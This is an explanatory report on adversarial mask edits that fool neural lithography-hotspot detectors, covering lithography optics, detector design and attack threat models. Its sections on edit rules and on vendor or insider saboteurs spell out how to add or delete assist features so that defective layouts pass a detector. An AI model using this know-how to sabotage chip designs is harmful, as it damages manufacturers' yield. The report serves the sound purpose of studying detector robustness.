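# Adversarial mask edits against neural lithography-hotspot detectors

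## How a chip layer is printed and how its weak spots are found

A lithography hotspot is a pattern in a chip layout that obeys all the manufacturer's geometric rules but is still likely to print defectively. Chipmakers want to find hotspots before they make the masks, because each one that reaches silicon reduces the number of working chips. Simulating the optics finds hotspots reliably but slowly, so researchers have trained neural networks to find them faster from pictures of the layout. In *Are Adversarial Perturbations a Showstopper for ML-Based CAD?* (2019), Liu, Yang and colleagues from New York University and the Chinese University of Hong Kong reported that small changes to the input can fool these networks, as they can image classifiers. The team added a few small shapes that obeyed the geometric rules to layouts containing hotspots. The additions covered on average half a percent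 of the area or less, and in up to 99.7% of cases they changed the network's classification from hotspot to non-hotspot. Simulation showed that the great majority of the edited layouts would still have printed defectively.

The attack is hard to understand without some optics, because it adds shapes of a kind that engineers routinely put on masks for good reasons.

### From mask to wafer

A chip is a stack of patterned layers, and photolithography prints the pattern of each. ASML's *Lithography principles* explains that the machine is essentially a projector. Light shines through a mask, a plate that carries the pattern at a larger scale, and lenses shrink the pattern and focus it onto a silicon wafer coated with a light-sensitive film called the resist. The machine then shifts the wafer and prints the next copy. Roughly speaking, the resist changes chemically only where the light exceeds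 a threshold, so the printed edge of a shape runs along the line where the brightness crosses that threshold.

How fine a pattern this can print follows from the Rayleigh criterion:

CD = k₁ · λ / NA

The smallest feature a machine can print, called the critical dimension (CD), is k₁ · λ / NA. Here λ is the wavelength of the light, NA (numerical aperture) measures how much light the lens can collect, and k₁ covers the other process factors. ASML's *CD = k1 • λ / NA* puts the physical limit of k₁ at 0.25. The most commonly used machines print with deep-ultraviolet light of 193 nm, and according to ASML's *Lenses and mirrors* they reach an NA of 1.35 by holding a layer of water between the lens and the wafer. These values give a minimum CD of about 36 nm, close to the 38 nm that ASML's *Light and lasers* reports for this light, which is about a fifth of the wavelength. Newer extreme-ultraviolet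 (EUV) machines use 13.5 nm light and lower the minimum to 10 nm or less, but chipmakers have shrunk their patterns along with it.

The distortion comes from what the lens fails to catch. *Depth of Focus*, a set of pages from an SPIE field guide to optical lithography, works through the simplest case, a mask of equal lines and spaces that repeat at a pitch p. Light leaves such a mask in separate beams, the diffraction orders, at spatial frequencies 0, 1/p, 2/p and so on. The lens lets through only frequencies up to NA/λ. The zero-order beam alone carries no pattern, just an even brightness, so at least one more beam has to enter the lens and interfere with it. If the light arrives straight on, the zero order and both first orders must fit, which makes the smallest pitch λ/NA and the smallest line half of that. (Tilting the light so that only one first order needs to fit is how k₁ gets from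 0.5 down towards 0.25.)

At that limit, the stripes on the wafer are smooth waves of brightness, because the lens doesn't capture the higher diffraction orders needed to form sharp edges and corners. Squares come out as rounded blobs, and lines come out shorter than drawn. The width of a line also depends on the shapes next to it.

### Why some patterns fail first

Even this blurred image would be manageable if it were always the same blurred image. It varies with focus and with exposure, meaning the dose of light. A higher dose pushes the threshold line outward and a lower dose pulls it in. A wafer that sits slightly above or below the plane of best focus does something worse: the zero and first orders now travel paths of different length. Once the difference reaches a quarter of a wavelength, as *Depth of Focus* derives, the two no longer interfere and the pattern disappears. The tolerable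 range of focus is

DOF = k₂ · λ / NA²

at least for dense patterns and modest apertures. A lens with a larger aperture resolves finer detail and pays for it with the square in depth.

A feature's process window is the set of focus and dose combinations at which it still prints within tolerance. *Lithography Calibration*, a set of notes from the university cleanroom UCSB Nanofab, gives an example with a dose of 14 ± 2 millijoules and a focus tolerance of ± 150 nm, for a total focus range, or depth of focus, of 300 nm. Leading-edge layers have much smaller windows. *Transforming Computational Lithography with AC and AI* (Mukhopadhyay, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a study by the chip designer NVIDIA and the Belgian research centre IMEC, measured an average depth of focus of 59 nm on EUV wafers with conventionally corrected masks.

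Every pattern on the layer has its own window, and the patterns with the narrowest windows fail first. On the IMEC wafers, the conventional masks printed well at best focus, so an inspection at that setting alone would have missed the failures that appeared with defocus. At 45 nm of defocus in one direction, isolated or nearly isolated lines shrank or pinched through. Defocus in the other direction merged neighbouring lines and facing line ends.

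### One via, with and without help

A via is a vertical connection between two metal layers, and designers draw it as a small square. *Adversarial Perturbation Attacks on ML-based CAD* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2020), the journal version of the 2019 study, uses vias 70 nm on a side, well below the common deep-ultraviolet wavelengths of 193 and 248 nm. If such a square is put on the mask exactly as drawn, only a small patch of it prints. An isolated opening of that size lets through little light and spreads it so widely that much of it misses the lens, so the brightness exceeds the resist threshold only near the middle.

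Engineers have two remedies and normally apply both. The first, optical proximity correction (OPC), adjusts the mask shapes in advance to offset the distortion. For the via, this means drawing the opening larger than the intended size until the via prints correctly. Software does this in a loop, which Mukhopadhyay and colleagues describe. It cuts the outline of each shape into short segments, simulates the printed contour, measures the error at each segment and proposes how to move it. It then drops any move that would make the mask unmanufacturable and repeats the process with the new mask.

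The other remedy leaves the via unchanged and adds sub-resolution assist features (SRAFs) near it. An SRAF is a separate mask shape, typically a thin rectangle, that is too small to print. *What is Lithography?*, by the chip-design software vendor Synopsys, describes SRAFs as improving the image by influencing the diffraction pattern. Light from the SRAF interferes with light from the via at the wafer. With good placement, the lone via diffracts light more as it would in a regular array, which prints more reliably when focus drifts. The light from the SRAF stays below the printing threshold, so it leaves no mark. In the simulated example of Liu and colleagues, two vias that barely printed on their own came out close to their drawn shape when surrounded by SRAFs.

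SRAFs are not part of the circuit, so adding or removing one does not change its wiring. But they always affect the optical image. A badly placed SRAF can spoil the image it was meant to improve, and an oversized one prints on the wafer. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues left SRAFs off their EUV masks because even the narrowest shape the mask rules allowed might have printed.

Engineers judge whether a via has printed well enough by its edge placement error (EPE), the distance between where an edge should print and where it does. Liu and colleagues measured the perpendicular distance from the centre of each of the via's four edges to the printed contour. They cut their layouts into clips, squares of 2,000 by 2,000 nm, and called a clip a hotspot if the EPE at any measuring point exceeded 2 nm, about 3% of the via's width. They describe this limit as typical of industry. A clip whose largest EPE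 is 2.1 nm therefore gets the opposite label from a nearly identical clip whose largest EPE is 1.9 nm.

Other groups define a hotspot differently. *A Systematic Study of Hotspot Detection in Physical Designs using Machine Learning* (2018), by Verma, Pack and Madhavan of the chipmaker GlobalFoundries, counted only places where a metal wire was liable to pinch or break. Accuracy figures from studies that use different definitions can't be compared directly.

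### Legal and still unprintable

Before a layout is made into a mask, it has to pass a design-rule check (DRC), a program that tests the geometry against a list of rules, such as the minimum width of a shape and the minimum spacing between two shapes. A layout that passes is DRC-clean. A modern chip has billions of polygons, and Mukhopadhyay and colleagues put the running time of the check in days.

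Hotspots are by definition what remains after it. The reason lies in how light adds up. Lithography simulators compute the brightness I at a point r on the wafer from a formula of this kind (the NVIDIA version also accounts for the thickness of the mask):

I(r) = Σₖ wₖ · |(M ⊗ Φₖ)(r)|²

M is the mask pattern. Each Φₖ is a blur kernel that describes how the light source and lens spread the light, wₖ is its weight, and ⊗ is convolution, which smears the mask with the kernel. Simple rules about gap width fail because of the square. If two nearby shapes contribute amplitudes a and b, the brightness is (a + b)², which is a² + b² plus a cross term 2ab that can brighten the spot or darken it. Each additional shape adds more cross terms, so whether a gap stays open depends on everything within optical reach of it, not just on its width. The kernels also change with focus, so the same gap can be safe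 at one focus setting and closed at another.

A chipmaker could in principle raise the minimum distances until no combination of neighbouring shapes failed, but the chip would grow and lose the benefit of the smaller process. Design rules are therefore a compromise that lets some bad patterns through. The single layout that Verma and colleagues studied, about 200 square millimetres in area, came with a list of 48,054 hotspots, all of them line breaks or near-breaks.

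A very small change in a layout can determine whether it prints with defects. *Location is All You Need* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows two clips that look the same except for a slight difference in one gap, but simulation finds defects in only one. According to the paper, a narrower shape is more likely to pinch and leave an open circuit, and a narrower gap is more likely to bridge and cause a short.

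### Simulation, libraries and learned detectors

The oldest way to find hotspots is to simulate the printing process. The program applies the brightness formula to the finished mask, applies the resist threshold, traces the contours and measures where they stray from the intended shapes. All the studies of neural detectors discussed here treat the result as the truth and score the network against it. However, Verma and colleagues noted in 2018 that no fast and accurate simulator covered every manufacturing step for a full chip, and that the available ones were slow and expensive to calibrate.

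Mukhopadhyay and colleagues recently estimated that a plant correcting 30 full mask layers a day would need 40,690 conventional servers drawing 37.6 megawatts, or about 1,360 server-days and 30 megawatt-hours per layer. This figure needs caution because it comes from a paper that promotes NVIDIA's own product. It also covers OPC, which simulates the same area repeatedly while adjusting edges, and imaging takes only around half of that running time. Checking a finished mask for hotspots should therefore take much less computing. Even so, the estimate helps explain why people avoid simulating a whole layer each time a designer moves a wire slightly.

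The same team reports that running OPC entirely on graphics processors made it 34 times faster on average, or 57 times faster when a neural network supplied the starting point. If such gains hold up outside the vendor's tests, simulation becomes practical in more places, and there is less reason to replace it with a neural network's prediction.

Pattern matching avoids most of the computation. Engineers build a library of layouts known to fail, and a program searches each new design for the same or similar shapes. This is fast, and accurate for anything that resembles an entry, but it misses patterns that nobody has seen fail before. Verma and colleagues compared the surroundings of 48,054 hotspots in the GlobalFoundries data, using a window 20 times the minimum wire pitch, and found 48,035 distinct patterns. Halving the window still left 47,997. A library of exact patterns from one half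 of that chip would therefore have caught almost none of the hotspots in the other half. Looser matching helps only to a point, because a small change in one gap can turn a good clip into a bad one.

Machine learning is an attempt to get speed without that blindness. Developers label many clips by simulation and train a classifier to reproduce the labels. The classifier should then learn how shapes relate to printability and apply this to new patterns, though Liu and colleagues describe that as only a hope. Wang and colleagues score such detectors by hotspot accuracy, the share of true hotspots they flag, and false alarms, the number of hotspot-free clips they flag.

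A classifier is trained to match labels, so it can rely on any pattern that correlates with them, without working out interference. Verma and colleagues found an example while preparing their data. Their clips centred on a hotspot all had a metal line through the middle, because a line break can only occur on a line. They discarded those clips, since a model could have scored well by looking for the central line without learning anything about breaks. A convolutional neural network, the type of image classifier used in most of the work on attacks, can also rely on patterns that no one has noticed and removed from the data.

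A hotspot detector saves time only when engineers skip simulating the clips it labels non-hotspot. Errors on those clips therefore go unnoticed, which makes them more serious than a slightly imperfect accuracy figure would suggest.

### Adversarial examples

Szegedy and colleagues, whom Liu and colleagues credit with the first description, observed that a tiny change to a neural network's input can change its output completely. In symbols, let f be a classifier that assigns a label to an input x. An adversarial example is x + r, where r is a change no larger than some small bound δ, such that

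f(x + r) ≠ f(x) although ‖r‖ ≤ δ

and the correct label has stayed the same. Liu and colleagues illustrate it with a photograph of a horse. Four altered copies look the same to a person, and a network labels them airplane, automobile, bird and cat.

Finding r by trial and error would take forever, but the network's own gradients point to it. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed a method that needs a single step, the fast gradient sign method. In the form that Liu and colleagues give, with slightly simplified notation, it reads

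x′ = clip( x + ε · sign( ∇ₓ ℓ(x, y\*) ) )

Here y\* is the correct label, and ℓ is the loss, a number that grows as the network assigns less probability to the correct label. The gradient ∇ₓ ℓ gives how fast the loss would rise as each pixel became brighter. The sign function reduces each of these rates to plus or minus one. Each pixel moves by the same small amount ε in the direction that raises the loss, and clip brings any value outside the permitted range back into it.

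The method works with a very small ε because the effects of many pixels add up. To a first approximation, the loss rises by ε times the sum of the absolute values of the gradients. Each pixel contributes almost nothing, but the contributions all raise the loss, and a 2,000 by 2,000 image has four million pixels. A variant targets a particular wrong label by stepping in the direction that lowers that label's loss. With only two labels, hotspot and non-hotspot, moving away from one means moving towards the other. Repeating the step several times with a smaller ε usually changes the label with less overall distortion.

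This does not carry over directly to a mask. In the clips of Liu and colleagues, each pixel stands for one square nanometre and is either 1, for a shape, or 0, for background. No real mask can have a pixel at 0.01, and rounding the result back to 0 or 1 erases every change smaller than one half, which undoes the attack. If the attacker takes a full step of 1 instead, the gradient is no longer a reliable guide to the effect, because it describes small changes. The formula would also switch on background pixels wherever the gradient is positive and switch off shape pixels wherever it is negative, filling the clip with specks and pinholes, some of them a nanometre across. These break the width and spacing rules by a wide margin, so the layout would fail DRC. Some of the holes would also fall inside the vias and damage the circuit.

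The correct label is also determined differently. In the horse example, a person who looks at the altered picture still sees a horse. For a mask, the correct label depends on what will physically print, and any edit to the mask alters the light. An edit may change the network's answer because it has fixed the defect, in which case the new answer is correct. An attacker needs an edit that changes the answer without fixing the defect.

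Liu and colleagues model such an edit on the stickers that earlier researchers designed to make image classifiers misread traffic signs. They chose this model because the stickers are in plain view but look innocuous, and a driver who notices one would at most suspect vandalism. A mask with SRAFs already carries many small rectangles that do nothing in the circuit, so one more, of a permitted size and at a permitted distance from its neighbours, looks like ordinary correction work.

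## How the neural detector turns a layout clip into a verdict

Liu and colleagues attacked a detector that first compresses each clip to about a three-hundredth of its size. A small convolutional network then uses the compressed version to estimate the probability that the clip is a hotspot. An extra rectangle on the mask therefore reaches the network only as a change in a few dozen numbers. The team built the detector from a published design and also made the layouts for training and testing the network.

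### The clips and their labels

The most widely used collection of labelled clips dates from a 2012 contest at the International Conference on Computer-Aided Design (ICCAD). It does not include the design rules needed to check that an edited clip is still legal, or the lithography settings needed to simulate whether it still prints badly.

The team therefore generated 10,403 clips of its own. For each one, a program drew a grating of parallel wires for a lower metal layer and added wires for an upper one. A via can join the two layers only where wires cross, so the program placed a via at each crossing with a preset probability. It then removed any via that broke the design rules, such as one less than 70 nm from another. Calibre, a commercial lithography tool, applied OPC and inserted SRAFs 100 to 500 nm from the vias.

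Calibre also simulated how each clip would print, and the team labelled a clip a hotspot if any edge of any via exceeded the 2 nm limit on EPE. The label doesn't record which via failed. In total, 3,615 clips, or 35%, were hotspots. The team drew 8,000 clips at random for training and kept the other 2,403 for testing.

Random placement makes the clips varied, but they don't come from working circuits, and it is unclear how well they represent the layouts a chipmaker would check.

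### From four million pixels to 12,800 numbers

Converting a clip to a 2,000 × 2,000-pixel image merges the layers of the layout file, so via pixels and SRAF pixels both have the value 1. The network can tell vias from SRAFs only by their shape and position.

Training on four million pixels per clip would be slow. The team therefore cut the image into 400 blocks of 100 by 100 pixels and applied a discrete cosine transform to each block. The transform, which JPEG compression also uses, describes a block as a mixture of ripples, some broad and some fine:

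D(k₁, k₂) = Σₙ₁ Σₙ₂ I(n₁, n₂) · cos[ (π/N₁)(n₁ + ½) k₁ ] · cos[ (π/N₂)(n₂ + ½) k₂ ]

I(n₁, n₂) is the pixel in column n₁ and row n₂ of the block. N₁ and N₂ are the block's width and height, both 100 here. The whole numbers k₁ and k₂ set how fine the ripple is horizontally and vertically. The coefficient D measures how closely the shapes in the block match that ripple.

If k₁ and k₂ are both zero, both cosines equal 1 and the formula counts the shape pixels. This zero-frequency term is 0 for an empty block and 10,000 for a full one. An SRAF of 40 by 90 nm covers 3,600 pixels, so it adds 3,600 to the term if it lies anywhere inside a single block. A via of 70 by 70 nm, as drawn, adds 4,900, so the SRAF adds almost three quarters as much as the via even though it never prints.

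The other coefficients also depend on position. For k₁ = 1 and k₂ = 0, the cosine falls from almost +1 at the left edge of the block to almost −1 at the right. The same SRAF, placed vertically, adds about 2,725 to this coefficient when it is against the left edge, adds nothing when it is centered, and subtracts about 2,725 when it is against the right edge.

Each coefficient is a weighted sum of pixels, so the contributions of separate shapes add up. An inserted SRAF changes its block's coefficients by the same amounts whatever else the block contains. Light on the wafer doesn't add up this way, because neighbouring shapes produce cross terms. The transform doesn't represent those terms, so the network has to learn their effect from the labels.

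A full transform of a block yields 10,000 coefficients, as many as the block has pixels. The team kept only the 32 with the lowest frequencies, which reduces the input from 4,000,000 values to 12,800, arranged 20 by 20 by 32. Under the usual ordering, by the sum of k₁ and k₂, the finest ripple among those 32 repeats about every 29 nm, which is fine enough to show that a 40 nm SRAF is present but not to reproduce its corners.

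Liu and colleagues report that little information is lost and that the loss does not affect the network's performance. Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2024) disagree in *Interpretable CNN-Based Lithographic Hotspot Detection Through Error Marker Learning*, arguing that keeping only the low frequencies discards part of the layout and, worse, destroys the spatial relations that determine whether it prints.

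To test whether the coarse input made the detector easy to fool, Liu and colleagues trained another network of the same architecture on 160 coefficients per block, five times as many as the original used. Their white-box attack fooled the new network in 100% of cases and needed an average of 2.9 added SRAFs, compared with 5.3 for the original. The extra detail gave no protection, and the attack may even have become easier.

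### Networks A and B

The compressed clip resembles an image of 20 by 20 pixels, one for each block, with 32 colour channels instead of three. The smaller of the team's two detectors, Network A, begins with a convolutional layer of 16 filters. Each filter slides over this image and combines each block with its eight neighbours, an area 300 nm across. A second convolutional layer, also with 16 filters, widens the area to 500 nm.

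A pooling step then keeps only the largest value in each two-by-two block, which shrinks the image to 10 by 10. Two more convolutional layers, with 32 filters each, and another pooling step produce a 5 by 5 by 32 array. All 800 values feed into a layer of 250 units, which connects to two outputs. A softmax function converts these outputs into two probabilities that add up to one. The detector labels the clip a hotspot if the probability of a hotspot is at least 0.5.

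Network B keeps 36 coefficients per block instead of 32 and has three convolutional layers instead of two before each pooling step. It also adds a third round of convolution and pooling, with 64 filters per layer, and has 500 units in the layer before the outputs. The team chose it because earlier research had found that deeper and more complex networks were harder to fool.

The published layer counts, 9 for A and 15 for B, include the input and the pooling steps. Only 6 layers in A and 11 in B have trainable weights. Based on the layer sizes, A has roughly 220,000 weights and B about 415,000. Both are very small by the standards of image recognition. Liu and colleagues found that making A deeper or more complex did not raise its accuracy.

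Non-hotspots outnumber hotspots almost two to one in the data, so a network could reach 65% accuracy on the test clips by labeling them all non-hotspots. To prevent this, the team weighted errors on hotspots more heavily in the training loss, aiming for about equal accuracy on both kinds of clip.

### Is a detector that misses 29% of hotspots a fair target?

Before any attack, Network A detects 71% of the hotspots in the test set and Network B detects 72%. Both also wrongly flag 28% of the non-hotspots. Network A therefore misses about 244 of the 841 hotspots and flags about 437 of the 1,562 non-hotspots. About 18% of the clips it labels safe are hotspots, compared with 35% of the whole test set.

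A critic could therefore object that the attack defeats a detector that already barely worked. A network that is wrong so often has evidently not learned much about printing, and many of its correct verdicts may lie just above the 0.5 threshold, where a small change in score would reverse them. Success against such a network would then be weak evidence about the detectors a chipmaker might actually use.

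Liu and colleagues reported the same accuracies in their 2019 preprint but defended them only in the journal version. There they explained that they had used the architecture, data processing and training procedure of the leading published detector. That detector was more accurate, but on different data, and they needed data they could simulate again after the attack. They added that a designer can raise hotspot accuracy by accepting more false alarms, whereas they had aimed for balance. They also cited another study in which the best existing method reached only about 70.6% accuracy overall and recognised 41.5% of non-hotspots, and they noted that their own networks' accuracy differed by less than 3% between training and test data. They said their main aim was to find out whether adversarial perturbations exist in chip design.

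The comparison with the 70.6% result is weak evidence because that result also comes from different data, which is the team's own reason for not comparing its detector with the better one. The small gap between training and test accuracy rules out memorisation, but it also shows that the network struggled with clips it had trained on. According to the team's later retraining experiment, Network A correctly classified 2,070 of its 2,774 training hotspots, or 75%.

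Reddy, Madkour and Makris independently support the point about data in *Machine Learning-Based Hotspot Detection*. They examined the ICCAD 2012 collection, on which published detectors routinely score about 98%. They ran a support vector machine, a much simpler kind of classifier, on basic measurements of how densely the shapes fill each area. It detected 98.00% of the hotspots with 0.07% false alarms, about as good as three deep networks. The hotspots in the test set closely resembled those in the training set, so detectors had little need to generalise.

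Reddy and colleagues then assembled a harder dataset and retrained two of the deep detectors on it, both from the line of research that introduced the cosine-transform input. Their hotspot accuracy fell to 67.83% and 77.02%. Of the 164 test hotspots that resembled nothing in the training set, one network found 23 and the other found 2. Given these results, 71% on randomly placed vias is not as poor as it seems beside the usual 98%.

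A detector of this kind can do much better than Network A. Wang and colleagues trained a cosine-transform network, also with four convolutional and two fully connected layers, on about 519,000 clips of metal wiring, and it detected 93.69% of the hotspots. The gap has no single explanation, because those clips show a different layer and hotspots are defined differently for them. Liu and colleagues also had only 8,000 training clips, and their labels depended on differences of a nanometre or two in the printed edge, either of which could have lowered Network A's accuracy.

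The objection is therefore valid if we consider only Networks A and B. It is somewhat weaker overall because the attack also fooled a detector that the team trained on ICCAD 2012 data and that had 92.7% hotspot accuracy. The team also attacked only hotspots that the network had classified correctly, so hotspots it missed from the start don't inflate the attack's success rate.

### Newer detectors

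Sun and colleagues used heatmaps to find which parts of a clip most influence a detector's verdict. For a cosine-transform network, the heatmaps often highlighted the corners and borders of the clip, where there was no defect. Other leading networks also sometimes relied on irrelevant features such as long metal edges.

Sun and colleagues address this by training their network on the location of the defect as well as on the label. Lithography simulation produces error markers, small outlines around the places where a shape would print badly, and earlier developers had used them only to decide the label. The network takes the whole image of a clip, scaled down from 1,110 by 1,110 pixels to 256 by 256. It first produces a map that assigns every pixel to a defect, the surroundings of a defect or the background. More layers then derive the verdict from this map. The markers were too small to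 learn well, at about 2.5% of the clip's area each, so the team moved their corners outward by 150 nm. This also brought in some of the neighbouring metal that causes the fault.

The network detected 99.78% of hotspots, missing 2 out of 888, and flagged 5.29% of harmless clips. It took 4.69 milliseconds per clip, while simulation took 3,779 milliseconds, about 800 times as long. Because harmless clips were far more common in the test set, the network raised about 815 false alarms, nearly as many as the hotspots it found.

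Wang and colleagues represented each clip as a graph, a set of points joined by links, instead of an image. They cut each metal polygon into rectangles and made each rectangle a point, described by the coordinates of two opposite corners. Links join touching rectangles from the same polygon, and rectangles from different polygons that face each other across a gap of less than 65 nm. The network updates each rectangle's description using those of the rectangles linked to it, repeats this four times, and pools the results into one verdict. The graph preserves exact positions and gives the network far fewer numbers to process than an image would.

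These are the results on two selections from the same family of metal-layer clips, with Wang and colleagues' cosine-transform network for comparison:

| Detector | Hotspots detected | Non-hotspots flagged | Time per clip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine-transform network | 93.69% | 6.2% | 2.14 ms |
| Graph network | 98.50% | 5.2% | 0.07 ms |
| Error-marker network | 99.78% | 5.3% | 4.69 ms |

The error-marker network ran on an older graphics card and different test clips, so small differences between it and the other two networks mean little. The graph network's lead over the cosine-transform network is more reliable because Wang and colleagues tested both on the same clips. That lead shrinks to about half a percentage point on the easier ICCAD 2012 data.

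Neither detector paper reports a test against adversarial edits, and nobody seems to have published one since. This is a little surprising because Kang Liu, the first author of both attack papers, also co-authored both detector papers. Sun and colleagues mention the attacks only as a separate line of research.

Higher accuracy on ordinary clips can't replace such a test. The error-marker network might resist better because its verdict depends on a map of the defect, so an attacker would have to erase the defect from the map or mislead the layers that process it. But Sun and colleagues show one hotspot that the network called safe even though the heatmap highlighted the right place. The graph network was built for metal wiring and would need changes to handle vias with SRAFs. Its present limit is 65 nm, so an SRAF 100 nm from a via would have no direct link to it, even though light from the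 SRAF affects how the via prints.

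## Who could edit the mask, and which edits pass the checks

An attacker must be able to change the layout before the hotspot detector processes it, and must gain from a wrong classification. The attack studies propose either an outside vendor who sells finished circuit blocks or a malicious designer inside the chip company.

### The vendor and the insider

Chip designers commonly combine their own work with parts bought from other firms, according to Pan, Chang and colleagues (2022) in *Robustify ML-Based Lithography Hotspot Detectors*. In Liu and colleagues' scenario, a vendor offers a hard macro, a circuit block with every shape already in its final position, and claims to have added the corrections the block needs to print well. Before buying, the designer checks the block with a neural hotspot detector, which may run locally or in the cloud.

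The block contains hotspots that would take work to repair, so the vendor adds sub-resolution assist features (SRAFs) near each one until the detector stops flagging it.

Liu and colleagues give the vendor two possible motives, profiting from a badly made block or sabotaging the buyer. The motive affects what counts as success. If an added SRAF happens to remove a hotspot, the edit has failed as sabotage, but a vendor who only wants the sale has lost nothing, because that part of the block is now as good as claimed. A saboteur may be content with a single hidden hotspot, while a vendor who wants the sale has to make the whole block look clean.

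The vendor also needs access to the detector. In a white-box attack, the vendor knows the detector's architecture and weights. In a black-box attack, the vendor can only submit layouts and read the output, which in these experiments includes the hotspot probability. Black-box access is plausible if the detector is a commercial product, since the vendor could buy a copy. The vendor could probably get the weights only if someone leaked them.

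Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Attacking a CNN-based Layout Hotspot Detector Using Group Gradient Method*, consider a malicious designer who sabotages the design process. In their diagram, the attack comes after resolution enhancement, which adds OPC and SRAFs, and before the neural detector. Clips that the detector flags go back for repair. The rest go on to tape-out, the handover of the finished layout for manufacturing. The next check in the diagram is inspection under an electron microscope.

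In a related study, *Bias Busters*, Liu, Tan and colleagues (2020) also consider an insider. The attacker is a designer whose team is replacing simulation with neural detection, but this designer poisons the detector's training data. The researchers expect the attack to waste design effort if someone finds the hidden hotspots before fabrication, and to lower the yield of working chips if nobody does.

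### What the edited layout has to satisfy

Yang and colleagues set four requirements for the edited layout:

- It stays as close as possible to the original.
- It is still a hotspot.
- The detector labels it a non-hotspot.
- The circuit keeps its function, and the layout breaks no design rule.

Each mask pixel is either on or off, so an edited clip's closeness to the original is measured by how few sub-resolution assist features (SRAFs) are added. Liu and colleagues allowed at most 20 added SRAFs per clip. Twenty of the largest permitted size would cover 72,000 square nanometres, or 1.8% of the clip.

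The search programs enforce three of these requirements as they run by counting the edits, querying the detector and rejecting illegal placements. They don't simulate the optics, so the attacker needs a separate lithography simulation afterwards to learn whether the clip is still a hotspot. An attacker with a simulator could use that run to discard any edit that accidentally repaired the defect.

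### The published edit rules

Liu and colleagues turn the requirement of a legal, working layout into four rules for insertions, which Pan and colleagues later adopted:

- The attacker adds shapes only to the SRAF layer of the layout file.
- Each inserted SRAF is a rectangle 40 nm wide and 40 to 90 nm long, in steps of 1 nm, placed horizontally or vertically.
- Any two SRAFs are at least 40 nm apart, measured in a straight line between their nearest points.
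- No inserted SRAF overlaps the forbidden zone, a square around each via whose edges lie 100 nm from the via's edges.

Restricting the attacker to the SRAF layer protects the circuit, because moving a via could break a connection. The size limits keep the added shapes looking like ordinary SRAFs. The two distance rules resemble the limits in real mask software. A conference abstract in the digital library of SPIE, an optics society, describes those software limits as size and distance constraints that keep SRAFs from harming the shapes meant to print.

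Suppose a via covers the square from 1,000 to 1,070 nm in both x and y. Adding 100 nm on every side gives a forbidden zone from 900 to 1,170 nm on both axes, with about 15 times the via's area. The original mask also has an upright SRAF to the right of the zone, covering x from 1,200 to 1,240 nm and y from 1,000 to 1,090 nm. The attacker wants to add a horizontal SRAF of 90 by 40 nm.

| Candidate covers (nm) | Deciding distance | Result |
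|---|---|---|
| x 1,270–1,360, y 1,020–1,060 | 30 nm from the existing SRAF | Fails |
| x 1,280–1,370, y 1,020–1,060 | 40 nm from the existing SRAF | Passes |
| x 1,270–1,360, y 1,120–1,160 | 30 nm across and 30 nm up, or 42 nm diagonally | Passes |
| x 1,050–1,140, y 1,160–1,200 | Overlaps the forbidden zone by 10 nm | Fails |
| x 1,050–1,140, y 1,170–1,210 | Touches the zone without overlapping it | Passes |

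The diagonal case depends on how a program measures distance. Pan and colleagues simplify the calculation by taking the larger of the horizontal and vertical gaps, which is 30 nm here, so their check would reject this candidate. The simplification rejects some legal edits but never accepts an illegal one.

The rules allow 101 different rectangles, counting both orientations. Liu and colleagues used only six, all horizontal and 40 to 90 nm long in 10 nm steps. They tried each one at 40 nm steps across the clip, leaving a 200 nm margin at the borders. Even with these limits, an average clip has about 1,600 legal placements, judging by their figures, or roughly one in six of the positions they tried. The search methods differ mainly in how they rank these placements.

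An inserted SRAF that follows the rules could still print on the wafer, because the rules limit its size but printing also depends on the light from its neighbours. The hotspot label wouldn't reveal this failure, because Liu and colleagues measured the EPE only on the edges of vias.

### Why removing an SRAF also counts

Liu and colleagues only inserted SRAFs. Yang and colleagues also let the attacker delete any SRAF already in the clip, arguing that an attack limited to insertions could miss more effective edits.

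Removing a shape meets the requirements for a valid edit almost automatically. It leaves the wiring unchanged, and it can't break a minimum-width or minimum-spacing rule because the remaining shapes keep their sizes and the gaps between them only grow. But it does change the light that reaches the nearby vias and the pixels that the detector reads.

Removals matter most in crowded clips, where forbidden zones and existing SRAFs leave little free space. An attacker may run out of legal insertions there but can still delete existing SRAFs. The result would pass a width-and-spacing check. To notice the deletion, an engineer would have to compare the edited mask with the original or with the output of a new run of the correction software.

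### How far the rules are from a foundry's

Liu and colleagues describe their rules as compatible with older 32 to 45 nm processes and point to a public 45 nm cell library for a similar layout. A foundry, which makes chips for other companies, imposes far more rules. Semiconductor Engineering's *Machine Learning Tools Help Bridge Design-To-Manufacturing Gap* reports that the number of manufacturability rules for a leading-edge process can overwhelm conventional design methods.

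More rules would leave fewer legal edits. Liu and colleagues expect this to speed up the search but make a successful edit harder to find, and they left this trade-off for later work. They also attacked a detector for metal layouts under different restrictions and succeeded somewhat less often, but the data and the detector had changed too, so the rules may not be the reason.

Some newer masks give an attacker even fewer options. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues, for instance, left SRAFs off their EUV masks, so there would be none to delete, and an inserted SRAF would stand out as the only one.

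### Who normally inserts SRAFs?

The vendor scenario assumes that a block arrives with its SRAFs in place, but in ordinary chip production they usually come later. De Bisschop's *OPC and pattern layout for lithography printability* explains that OPC software converts the intended pattern into the one on the mask, and that on critical layers its output includes the SRAFs. The reference page *Optical Proximity Correction (OPC)* adds that every modern layout passes through such software, which uses a calibrated model of the exposure process, before mask fabrication.

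This normally happens at the foundry. According to Tech Design Forum's *A methodology of integrated post tape-out flow*, a foundry that has received a customer's data conventionally runs a design-rule check, performs preparatory operations such as shrinking shapes, applies OPC, checks the corrected mask, and then fractures the shapes into pieces for the mask-writing machine. In Pan and colleagues' scenario, the purchased block also goes to the foundry for "further mask synthesis", the stage that would normally create the SRAFs, even though the vendor has already supplied some.

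The vendor scenario is conceivable, though. *Optimal insertion points for OPC and PSM in design flows*, an older trade article in Semiconductor Digest, reports that workshop participants thought OPC was best suited to layout verification, alongside DRC and before tape-out. In that process, the layout would be corrected before it reached the foundry. The article is evidence that engineers considered this arrangement, but not that vendors sell corrected blocks today.

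It is also unclear whether a foundry would keep a vendor's SRAFs or replace them with its own. It has good reason to replace them, because it has a model of its own machines and because the best SRAFs near the edge of a block depend on neighbouring circuits that the vendor never saw. If the SRAFs are on a separate layer, as in the files of Liu and colleagues, they are also easy to delete.

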